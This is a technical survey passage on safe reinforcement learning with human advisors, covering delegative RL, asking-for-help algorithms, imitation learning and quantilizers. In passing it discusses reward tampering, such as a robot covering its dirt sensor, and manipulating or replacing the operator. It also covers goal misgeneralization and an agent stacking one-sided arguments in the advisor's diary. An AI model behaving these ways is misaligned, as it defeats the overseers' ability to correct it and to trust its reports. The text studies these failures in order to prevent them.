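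The condition almost rules out long-term errors but allows frequent short-term ones. Suppose again that one action enters a trap, one idles for a round and one earns 1, and let the horizon t be a million rounds. As a rough guide, take β to be t^(2/3), which is 10,000. Entering the trap loses nearly all value, so the advisor does it with probability at most about exp(−10,000). Idling loses only a millionth of the value, so she can idle up to 99 times for every 100 times she takes the action that earns 1. On her own, she is then sure of only about half the attainable reward.

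The agent can still learn what the advisor wants, because she takes the useful action slightly more often than she idles. Detecting a difference of one per cent takes on the order of 10,000 observations, which is also about t^(2/3). After that, the agent can always take her most frequent action. But this inference fails if her most frequent action is not the best one.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) removes this restriction by letting the agent observe the reward. The agent no longer has to infer the best action from the advisor's habits, so it is enough for the advisor to take that action rarely.

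| | Near-optimal advisor | Merely sane advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reward | Advisor only | Agent as well |
| Environments | General | Finite Markov decision processes |
| Best action | Must be the most frequent | Probability above ε |
| Trap actions | Probability shrinks as the horizon grows | Probability zero |
| Total regret over horizon t | Of order t^(2/3) | Of order t^(3/4) |
| Delegations | Of order t^(2/3) | Of order t^(1/4) |

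Kosoy describes the new assumption as much weaker. It does require much less skill from the advisor, but its condition on traps is stricter, because the advisor must now never enter one, whereas before it only had to be very unlikely to.

The change also requires the designers to supply a reward signal that expresses what they want, which the advisor's behaviour previously conveyed. If they reward the wrong thing, the agent will pursue it as far as the advisor's range of possible actions allows.

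The result also covers fewer environments. Kosoy believed that it would extend well beyond finite Markov decision processes, though not to arbitrary environments, and later constructed a counterexample. In it, the agent takes action a or b any number of times and then takes c, which ends the first phase. Rewards come only in a second phase of the same length. The frequency of rewards equals the share of a in the first phase in one environment, and the share of b in the other.

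A single wrong choice between a and b loses only about one round's reward, so an advisor who tosses a coin each time is sane in spirit. The two environments and their advisors look exactly alike until the agent takes c, and by then it is too late to change anything. Many small errors add up to an irreparable loss, though none of them was a trap action.

### Corrupt states

An agent that observes a reward signal may find ways to tamper with it. For example, a cleaning robot that gets its reward from a dirt sensor can cover the sensor and receive the maximum reward while the room stays dirty. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable in it. In practice, this includes states where the channel between the operator and the machine has been sabotaged, or where the operator has been manipulated or replaced.

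Kosoy handles such states by requiring the advisor to be sane only in uncorrupt states and assuming nothing about her behaviour elsewhere. The agent starts in an uncorrupt state, and the advisor's actions must never lead from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one. Some nearly optimal action must always be certain to avoid corruption, so that the agent loses almost no reward in the long run by avoiding it. The hypotheses must also agree about the reward wherever they agree that the state is uncorrupt.

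The algorithm hardly changes. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces all corrupt states with a single inescapable state that gives no reward. Corruption then becomes an ordinary trap, the advisor is sane in the modified environment, and the original proof applies.

The robot may consider two hypotheses. Under the first, covering the sensor is the best way to clean, and the advisor would cover it with probability above ε. Under the second, covering the sensor corrupts the reward, and the advisor would never do it, so the robot delegates to her. Each time she leaves the sensor uncovered, the first hypothesis becomes less likely, and the robot eventually discards it without having to find out what reward it would get with the sensor covered.

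In *New paper* (2019), its announcement of Kosoy's paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that these results did not fit into the paper. MIRI adds that the protection from traps also covers harmful self-modification, and describes the result on corruption as a guarantee that nobody will ever tamper with the agent's reward or advice. The guarantee is not absolute, because the agent can still discard the true hypothesis with a small probability.

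The earlier essay handled corruption by making a much stronger assumption, that the advisor behaves as if the agent would do the worst possible thing from the moment corruption occurred. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this is generally too strong, since by then the agent may have learned enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor.

### Can a soft maximiser keep anyone out of traps?

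In the discussion of the earlier essay, a reader objected that a soft maximiser sometimes takes trap actions, so an agent that relies on one should have linear regret.

Kosoy replied that this holds for a fixed policy. If a policy has a fixed probability p of entering a trap, its regret over t rounds is at least proportional to p·t. But in the theorem, the agent's and advisor's policies both depend on the horizon. As t grows, p shrinks towards zero, so p·t grows more slowly than t.

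The reply is correct, but it requires the advisor to become more careful as the agent plans further ahead. Human error rates do not fall just because a machine has a longer planning horizon. A person who takes a catastrophic action once in a million opportunities has a β of about 14, which, measured against t^(2/3), is enough for a horizon of about 50 rounds. The comparison is crude because the condition concerns growth rather than particular values, but no record of human behaviour could support an error rate like exp(−10,000).

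The same reader asked why the agent would not always delegate if acting alone always carries some risk. Kosoy answered that no outcome is infinitely bad in this framework, so the agent can accept a risk that vanishes as the horizon grows. Always delegating would also lose much of the reward, as it does with the advisor who idles half the time.

### Does the theorem really cover traps?

A commenter named michaelcohen raised a different objection to the 2017 essay. One of its proofs assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. He concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic processes, which have no traps because every state can always be reached again. In that case, the theorem would cover only environments where the agent doesn't need an advisor. The discussion below *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*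 ends without a reply from Kosoy.

The objection seems to rest on a misreading. In the two-environment example, the agent can reach the trap from the starting state but cannot get back. The process is therefore not ergodic, but it still satisfies the proof's assumption, which only removes states that could never occur.

The objection is still partly right. The advisor's caution confines the agent to actions that lose no value in the long run, where it can recover from any mistake. The rest of the proof resembles the usual analysis of posterior sampling in environments without traps. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the advisor being as cautious as the definition requires.

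### Why suppose that such an advisor exists?

Kosoy acknowledged in the 2017 essay that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. It is especially demanding when a disaster is already approaching. Suppose a reactor has a one per cent chance of melting down every hour until someone finds the right valve. Each hour of delay then loses about one per cent of all future value, so hesitating counts as a trap action. A sane advisor would have to take the best course of action at once, so an assumption meant to require only modest skill would require near-perfect competence. Kosoy considered this a serious limitation, because the ultimate aim was to use AI to prevent catastrophes that people cannot prevent themselves.

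Later work relaxes this condition by dividing the uncorrupt states into safe and dangerous ones and letting the advisor lose long-term value at a small rate while the danger lasts. Under suitable conditions, the agent prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, even though the advisor alone would almost certainly fail. The advisor must still be sane once the danger has passed.

A more general worry is that an advisor who avoids every trap must in some sense know the true environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that this is unrealistic but argues that any guarantee requires such knowledge, for the same reason that no unaided algorithm succeeds in both environments.

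The essay therefore also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies, the agent's performance approaches the best possible, judged by the advisor's beliefs. This premise is much easier to defend, but it makes the agent safe only as far as the advisor can judge, rather than safe in the real environment. If she is confidently wrong about a trap, the agent will be wrong about it too.

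Another critic asked how the advisor could judge the agent's situation without understanding its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that an advisor might be sane when left alone but not when working with the agent, because she cannot see the reasoning behind a plan she has to take over. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary and record her reasoning in it whenever she acts. Because the agent can only do what the advisor might do, it would then have to explain its plans in the diary too.

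The critic's example was an agent that starts building a nuclear reactor which the advisor does not understand. Kosoy answered that she would never build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the agent would not either. Her answer was an informal proposal rather than a theorem, and she later acknowledged a gap in it. The agent could fill the diary with every argument the advisor might come up with for a plan, and leave out all the arguments against it.

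## A mentor who may make mistakes

Kosoy's theorem does not apply to an advisor who has even a tiny chance of entering a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow their mentor to take dangerous actions, but their theorem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. The theorem also covers infinitely many states, none of which has to recur, whereas Kosoy's assumes a finite world.

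### Chances that multiply

At each step t of a T-step run, the agent observes a state sₜ and either chooses an action aₜ or queries the mentor, whose action then takes effect. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened so far. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run is the product of μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) over all T steps. This holds even if the dangers at different steps are related, because each factor is conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

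The agent never observes these probabilities. A surgeon finds out whether a patient died, but not how likely the death was. So the agent learns only by seeing what the mentor does when it asks. She follows a fixed policy m, which assigns one action m(s) to each state. The regret is

ln ∏ μₜ(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − ln ∏ μₜ(sₜ, aₜ),

where ∏ stands for the product over all steps. If the mentor would get through the run with probability 0.9 and the agent does so with probability 0.81, the regret is ln(0.9/0.81), or about 0.105.

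Regret uses a logarithm because the plain difference between the two probabilities, though easier to read, becomes meaningless on long runs. A mentor who is 99 per cent safe at each step has only a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps, so an agent that is certain to fail trails her by only 0.004 percentage points. The logarithm still distinguishes the two. Even an agent that is 98 per cent safe at each step has a regret of about 10 against this mentor.

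The logarithm also requires the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe to stay above a fixed positive number at every step. Plaut and colleagues describe this as assuming that she "cannot be abysmal". They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications where no such mentor exists, but the proof does not use this advice to designers.

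Sublinear regret is much too weak a standard here, because it only requires the average regret per step to go to zero. Suppose the agent adds a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps. This average goes to zero as T grows. But over a million steps, the added risk is one in a thousand per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The total regret therefore has to go to zero.

Total regret against a perfect mentor goes to zero as the planned horizon T increases, even though regret can only accumulate within a single run. The designers fix T in advance and choose the agent's settings to suit it, so an agent built for a longer run is more cautious from its first step.

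### Learning from similar states

If no state ever recurs, the agent depends entirely on local generalization to make use of what the mentor shows it. Formally, the assumption requires a number L such that, for all states s and s′ and every step t,

|μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in state s by taking the mentor's action for s. The second is the chance of avoiding it in s by taking her action for s′ instead. The right side is L times the distance between s and s′, which the model represents as points in n-dimensional space.

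Suppose a robot walks towards a ledge in half-metre steps, and its state is its distance from the edge. One mentor keeps walking as long as she has at least half a metre left. She never falls, but she steps forward just outside that distance and stops just inside it, so an agent that copies her step from just inside goes over the edge. The left side of the inequality is then 1 while the distance between the two states is almost zero, so no L is large enough. Local generalization therefore holds here only if the mentor keeps a safety margin. If she stops a metre from the edge, for example, L = 2 is enough, because the agent could make a fatal mistake only by copying what she does in a state at least half a metre away from its own.

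The assumption does not require the mentor to be safe. A mentor who always steps forward, even over the edge, satisfies the inequality for any L because she does the same thing in every state. The assumption means that her example carries over to similar states, whether it is good or bad.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, she can probably ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots are not really similar, and a better numerical description of them would place them further apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or this description, but it does need to know how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state where it asked for help.

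Local generalization is not enough by itself, because it holds in the environment used to prove that an agent must keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The states in that environment are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many equal sections, and a coin toss determines which of two actions is right in each section. The wrong action does no harm at the edges of a section and the most harm in the middle, so a query in one section gives no information about the next.

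For a run of a million steps with 10,000 queries, the proof uses 100,000 sections, so the agent never queries the mentor in at least nine tenths of them. In those sections, the agent is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 400,000, but the agent takes roughly 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about one in three. With ten billion steps and a million queries, that chance falls to about four in a million, even though the mentor in this example never causes a catastrophe.

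Her policy in this example is too irregular to learn. The positive theorem therefore assumes that her policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. With two actions, the VC dimension of a class is the largest number of states to which its policies can assign actions in every possible combination. Policies of the form "brake above a certain speed" have a VC dimension of 1, while the coin-toss policies above have a dimension of 100,000.

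The theorem holds if the class has finite VC dimension and the environment cannot concentrate too much probability on a few states. It also holds for any sequence of states if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even simple thresholds don't meet. These conditions are standard for online learning in settings where catastrophes cannot happen. However, Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is unavoidable in general if local generalization fails, even when the VC dimension is finite.

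### When the agent asks

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which would do well if catastrophes were impossible, with a rule for asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, gives the more general version. At each step:

1. The default learner proposes an action. One suitable learner gives every candidate policy a weight and chooses between actions in proportion to the weights behind them.
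2. The agent searches its stored states for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, or there is none, the agent queries the mentor, does what she does, and stores the state with her action.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also queries the mentor at random steps, about k times in total, to train the default learner. Each policy that disagrees with her answer then loses weight.

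The test in step 2 depends on the action as well as the state. If an automated car has often seen its mentor brake in fog but never accelerate, braking counts as familiar but accelerating does not. The car therefore asks the mentor when the learner proposes to accelerate in fog.

The algorithm's learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps where its proposal differs from what the mentor would do, and the familiarity test limits the extra risk from each mistake. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, so by local generalization the extra risk is at most Lε. The total extra risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

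A smaller ε reduces the risk each mistake adds, but the agent needs more queries before its stored states cover the space. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Apart from constants and logarithms, the agent then makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and the total extra risk is of order L·T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows. In one dimension, a run of 10¹² steps has about a thousand mistakes, each adding a risk of at most L/1,000,000, so the total is at most about L/1,000. The agent queries the mentor at about one step in a thousand.

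### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues show that the same algorithm, unchanged, also guarantees high reward, which may seem surprising because avoiding catastrophe does not by itself make an agent useful. They consider a Markov decision process that may contain traps and never resets. The agent and the mentor each start from the same state and act alone for T steps, except when the agent queries the mentor. Regret is the difference between their expected total rewards.

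The proof splits this regret into two parts. Write r(s, a) for the reward, sₜ for the states the agent reaches and sₜᵐ for the states the mentor would reach on her own run. In expectation,

- state-based regret is Σ r(sₜᵐ, m(sₜᵐ)) − Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)),
- action-based regret is Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Adding the two parts cancels the middle sum. State-based regret measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's if the mentor chooses the actions in both. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the total regret is T − 1. All of it is state-based, because in Hell the mentor could do no better than the agent.

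The catastrophe theorem controls the state-based part because its bound holds for many definitions of catastrophe at once. The agent never observes μ, so its behaviour cannot depend on μ, and a single run satisfies the bound for every μ that obeys local generalization. The proof can therefore pick any set of states for each step and define μ as the probability that the next state falls in that set, so that "catastrophe" means landing outside it.

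Let R be the bound on the total extra risk, added up over the steps. It follows that at every step, and for every set of states, the agent's probability of being in the set differs from the mentor's by at most R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this costs at most R per step and the state-based regret is at most T·R. The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, which is smaller. Since R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), the total regret is of order

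L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again apart from logarithms and constants that describe the policy class and the environment. The number of queries has the same exponent. Both are sublinear, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's or exceeds it, while the agent asks less and less often. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier result gave such a guarantee for processes with traps and infinitely many states.

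The exponent is close to 1 unless the space has very few dimensions. The average regret per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(2n+2) times as many steps. In one dimension, that is 10,000 times as many. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22 and the factor is 10²², so a one-second run would have to last more than 300 trillion years. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. The rate of queries falls just as slowly as the average regret.

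The difficulty is that the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and this agent learns about each region only by asking. Catastrophes are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained exactly the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable. Starting with recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of queries considerably, though the paper does not analyse this.

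*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) studies a related problem that arises when a language model sorts incoming texts into categories. An agent receives each text as a point in a d-dimensional space and either calls a costly expert or guesses without feedback. The texts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so a wrong guess cannot lead the agent into a worse situation later.

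### The standard the mentor sets

These theorems hold without assuming that the mentor is safe, but anyone who wants to conclude that the agent is safe must add that assumption. Suppose a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9 over a whole run, whatever states the agent reaches. An agent with regret 0.01 then avoids catastrophe with probability at least 0.9·e^(−0.01), or about 0.891. As the regret goes to zero, this lower bound approaches 0.9 but never exceeds it. The agent may be safer than its mentor, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

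If 0.9 is instead her chance of surviving each step, she survives ten steps with probability 0.35 and a hundred with probability 0.00003. An agent with zero regret does no better than her. For her to survive a million steps with probability 0.9, her risk per step must be about one in ten million.

The regret bound improves as the run length T grows, but a mentor with a fixed risk per step becomes less likely to survive. If that risk is one in ten million, her chance of surviving a hundred million steps is about 0.005 per cent. In one dimension with L = 1, the agent's regret at that horizon is about 0.01, so the agent matches her closely, but neither is likely to survive. The theorem is useful for safety over long runs only if the mentor's risk per step is lower for longer runs. Kosoy's near-optimal advisor had to meet a similar condition.

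The agent also inherits the mentor's limits in earning reward. Kosoy's agent can outperform an idle advisor because it observes rewards, but an agent that learns only from queries would learn to idle too.

In the catastrophe model, the mentor's product uses the states that the agent reaches, and this can hide a danger. Suppose a driver has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing a route safely on her own. The agent takes one turning that she would not take. The turning itself is harmless, but it leads to an icy bend where even she would crash one time in ten. From there the agent does exactly what she would do. Its regret is zero at every step, because the turning had no immediate risk and no one could do better on the bend by her standard. Yet the risk of a crash has risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent. (Whether she would still drive as well in a situation she never gets herself into is a further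 question.)

The reward theorem deals with the icy bend, because it compares the agent with a mentor on her own run. Its proof shows that the agent's chance of being in any set of states differs from hers by at most R, so the agent can reach icy bends only slightly more often than she does. If a catastrophe is a state that nothing can leave, the same argument gives

P(agent causes catastrophe) ≤ P(mentor causes catastrophe alone) + R.

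With this transfer theorem, the designers can use her record when she acts alone.

Allowing the mentor to make mistakes requires a stronger form of local generalization. The inequality must now hold for where actions lead, not just for whether they are safe. In any state s, the probability of reaching any given set of next states must differ by at most L‖s − s′‖ between the mentor's action for s and her action for s′. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on whichever side has more room. When the obstacle is almost central, both sides are equally safe, so she satisfies the inequality in the catastrophe model. But the two actions put the car in different places, and a tiny change in the obstacle's position switches her from one to the other, so no L satisfies the stronger inequality at that point.

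A description that placed the two situations far apart would solve this problem, just as a better description of the spots would solve the X-ray problem. But the agent's measure of distance would then have to reflect which side she will choose, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. So the stronger conclusion may be hardest to reach where a competent mentor chooses between two good options.

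### Premises about everything else

Without the assumption that the mentor is safe, the proof depends more heavily on other assumptions. Her policy must belong to the known class, and it must give the same answer whenever the same state occurs. If she decides differently when she is tired, her policy meets this second condition only if the state includes her tiredness. The model also assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

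A learner that knows the class may still be unable to search it. For a class of VC dimension d, the default learner replaces the class with a finite list of policies and must update a weight for each one. The proof allows up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps. With d = 10 and a million steps, that is up to about 10⁷⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues cite methods that might avoid writing out such lists, but say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

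The mentor must also answer at once. In the model, the agent asks, sees her action and takes it within a single step, and the environment does not change in the meantime. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if its backup driver needs two seconds to respond, and by then the right action may have changed.

The safety guarantee depends most on the premise that the agent detects unfamiliar states perfectly. Local generalization limits the loss from a mistake to Lε only if the agent correctly measures the distance to its stored states. If it wrongly treats a new state as familiar, a single mistake could be fatal. In the one-dimensional example with 10¹² steps, the learner makes about a thousand mistakes. If just one of them occurs in an unfamiliar state that the agent takes for a familiar one, the proof no longer rules out a near-certain catastrophe at that step. Longer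 runs make this worse, because the number of mistakes grows with T while ε shrinks.

Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the system learned from, and call such detection a major open problem. Even good detectors might not be enough, because, as Plaut and colleagues note, nobody knows whether the standard methods measure distance in a space where local generalization holds. For example, a detector could rate two images as similar because they share a background, even though they differ in a small foreground object that matters for safety.

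Some tasks have no mentor. For those, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as a person becomes careful about food after food poisoning. Their model cannot represent this because its agent learns only from queries.

### Experiments with agents that ask

Experiments have tested the idea of asking for help, though not the theorems. An early paper, *When to Ask for Help* (Xie et al., 2022), trained agents on simulated control tasks with irreversible states that were unknown at the start. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid these states, and asks for human intervention if the agent enters one anyway. It needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. But the agent asks after the error, so the method suits errors that a person can still fix. Plaut and colleagues consider catastrophes that nobody can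 undo, so their agent has to ask before it acts.

Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), including Plaut, studied a different failure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The paper uses CoinRun, a platform game well known for this failure. If the coin is always at the far end of the level during training, an agent can learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. This becomes visible only when someone moves the coin. The agent still plays competently, so people can't tell from its skill that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

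The experiments let agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. They compared several rules for when to ask, and asking consistently improved performance. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) announced the paper, it answered "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but added that the current methods had substantial weaknesses. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists a 2025 sequel by the same four researchers, *YRC-Bench*, a benchmark for learning to coordinate with experts.

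These results concern game-playing agents from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. They support the claim that asking helps even when an agent recognises unfamiliar situations imperfectly. They cannot show how much imperfection is tolerable when errors are permanent, because failing a level of CoinRun affects only that level.

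## Copying a supervisor whose policy must be learned

An agent that copies a safe supervisor is not necessarily safe, because it acts on its model of her, and even a good model may assign some probability to an action she never takes. More data usually makes that probability smaller but not zero, since no finite record can show that she would never do something. Plaut and colleagues have their agent ask the supervisor in unfamiliar states, so it needs a reliable measure of the distance between states. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* asks when its models of the supervisor disagree about what she would do, which requires no such measure.

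### The lowest probability that any leading model gives

The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and gives each one a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever she chooses an action. Its own choices are no evidence about her. At each step:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the leading ones. A candidate counts as a leading model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it.
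2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. It queries with the probability that is left over, and the demonstrator's choice takes effect.

Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The first three are leading models when α is 0.05, and all four are leading models when α is 0.005. There can never be more than 1/α leading models.

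Suppose there are three leading models and two actions:

| | Action a | Action b | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If model 2 is correct, the demonstrator chooses a in 60 per cent of the queries. The total probability of a is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 if she acted alone. If a fourth leading model assigned probability 0 to a and 1 to b, the imitator would never take a on its own. It would take b with probability 0.3 and query with probability 0.7, however little weight the fourth model had.

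Taking the minimum over the leading models blocks any action to which one of them assigns zero probability. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models instead, so it could still take that action if any other model assigned it a positive probability.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees hold as long as the demonstrator's true policy remains a leading model, and a posterior weight of at least α is enough for that. The probability that the weight ever falls below α is at most α/w, where w is the policy's prior weight. The reciprocal of the weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, whatever the demonstrator does. A positive quantity of this kind reaches 1/α with probability at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w.

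While the true policy is leading, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. If θ is the probability of a query, queries add θ times her probability of taking that action. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she were acting, or 1.2 times in the example, and these factors multiply over a whole run.

Let δ be the probability that she causes some event within T steps when she acts alone, and let p be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while her policy remains leading. The proof arrives at

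p ≤ δ · exp((T²s/p)^(1/3)), with s = A(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions. The unknown p appears on both sides because the imitator's queries are limited only on average over all runs. A rare event might happen in exactly those runs where the imitator queries far more than usual, so that the factors 1 + θ build up.

If δ is zero, then so is p, and the only remaining risk is α/w. The imitator is therefore well suited to avoiding events that the demonstrator never causes. For other events, the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, a hundred steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, it limits p to one per cent only if δ is at most about 10^(−42,800).

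The query theorem bounds the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities, over all time, by s. Queries can continue forever but become rarer, with at most s^(1/3) · T^(2/3) expected in the first T steps. The probabilities are cubed because the usual analysis bounds the sum of squared disagreements between models on observed data, and the imitator observes the demonstrator only with probability θ, which adds a third factor. Cohen and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between the imitator's run and the demonstrator's grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the divergence per step shrinks to zero.

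A smaller α makes the true policy more likely to stay among the leading models, but it also requires more models to agree before the imitator acts, and the bound on queries grows as 1/α³. Because α has to be well below w, the bound effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. They also cannot say in general how to choose α, because designers would have to estimate w for a policy they do not know. An initial period of pure demonstration can help. If half the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the true policy's weight.

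In practice the imitator can need far fewer queries than the bounds allow. In the travel-agency example, with about half a million candidates and α = 10⁻¹⁴, it made about 487 queries on average in runs of 32,768 steps. If the candidates have equal prior weights, the theorem's limit is about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries. Three steps in eight bring a booking, so the imitator queried the supervisor on about 4 per cent of bookings. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

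Such a small α also made the imitator cautious in this run. At step 1,000, the true probability of one combination of features for the second client was 2/9. The imitator gave it only 1/9 because one leading model did, even though that model's weight was about one in four million.

The theorems assume realizability, which also requires the true policy to depend only on the history the imitator sees. If this assumption fails, Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator would still rarely cause certain bad events if the best approximation on its list rarely causes them, but they do not prove this.

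### Quantilizers

The imitator can do little to improve on the demonstrator's results. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is meant to improve on them while limiting the harm. It needs a base policy, such as a person's way of choosing, and a utility function, which may omit some harms. It ranks actions by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base policy. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, and the actions in that tenth that are more common under the base policy are more likely to be picked.

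*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* states the supervisor premise as an assumption about average cost: the cost is unknown and never negative, but its expected value under the base policy is below a known limit. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to believe this: a teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but she should not leave out mistakes she often makes herself.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy, C(a) its unknown cost, and c the expected cost of the base policy. The quantilizer gives an action in the top fraction the probability D(a)/q, and gives the others zero (an action on the borderline gets something in between). Its expected cost is therefore at most

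Σ (D(a)/q) · C(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)C(a) = c/q.

Suppose a planner is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and one of them would cause 1,000 units of hidden harm. Her expected harm is 1 unit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest utility. If the harmful plan is among them, the expected harm is 10. With q = 0.01, it can be 100. An agent that always takes the plan with the highest utility may cause the full 1,000. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives the same limits for the two quantilizers, 10 and 100 times the planner's expected harm.

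Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal when the designers know only that the base policy's expected cost is bounded. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, no other method then achieves more reward under a given limit on worst-case expected cost. Any strategy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy could break the limit, because all of the hidden cost might come from that action.

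One objection to agents that aim for a good result rather than the best one is that they might build a second agent that maximises utility, since this is an effective way to get a good result. The same factor limits this risk for a quantilizer, which can build such an agent at most 1/q times as often as the base policy would.

The premise fails if actions can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. Suppose the planner is equally likely to choose a plan with a hidden cost of a million and another with a hidden benefit of a million. These cancel out on average, so her policy looks harmless, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful plan and exclude the beneficial one. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only imitation keeps its guarantee in that case. The paper also favours imitation when the utility function barely distinguishes between actions, since departing from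 the base policy then adds risk for little gain.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a quantilizer is used repeatedly. Suppose a supervisor takes action b with probability 0.1 at each step, independently, and taking b ten times in a row causes a disaster. Over ten steps, the supervisor causes the disaster with probability 10^(−10). If b has the highest utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at every step, and the disaster is certain. The quantilizer can multiply an action's probability by up to 10 at each step, so it can multiply the probability of a ten-step sequence by up to 10^10.

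An agent that quantilizes once, over complete ten-step plans, keeps the factor at 10. But it has to compare whole plans, and it can't improve on the supervisor as much at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the hidden cost is a penalty added to the reward. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption excludes disasters that depend on a particular combination of steps, such as the ten in a row, unless the state records those steps.

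### Penalising departures from a learned model

Developers of language models use a related method. They train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it produce text that earns a high reward, while penalizing its KL divergence from the predictive model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all leading language models were trained this way.

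The penalty limits how far the agent can move from the base policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the base probability of each output by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If total reward lies between 0 and R, in units where the penalty has weight 1, no output becomes more than e^R times as likely. For ten steps with a reward of up to 1 each, that factor is about 22,000. As with a quantilizer, the limit weakens as the run gets longer.

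Training on the supervisor's choices keeps the divergence from her policy to the learned model small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the model small. However, neither limits the divergence from the agent to the supervisor. Suppose she never takes action b, while the model and the agent both take it one time in a hundred. The divergence from her to the model is only about 0.01, and the divergence from the agent to the model is zero. But the divergence from the agent to her is infinite, because the agent does something she never does.

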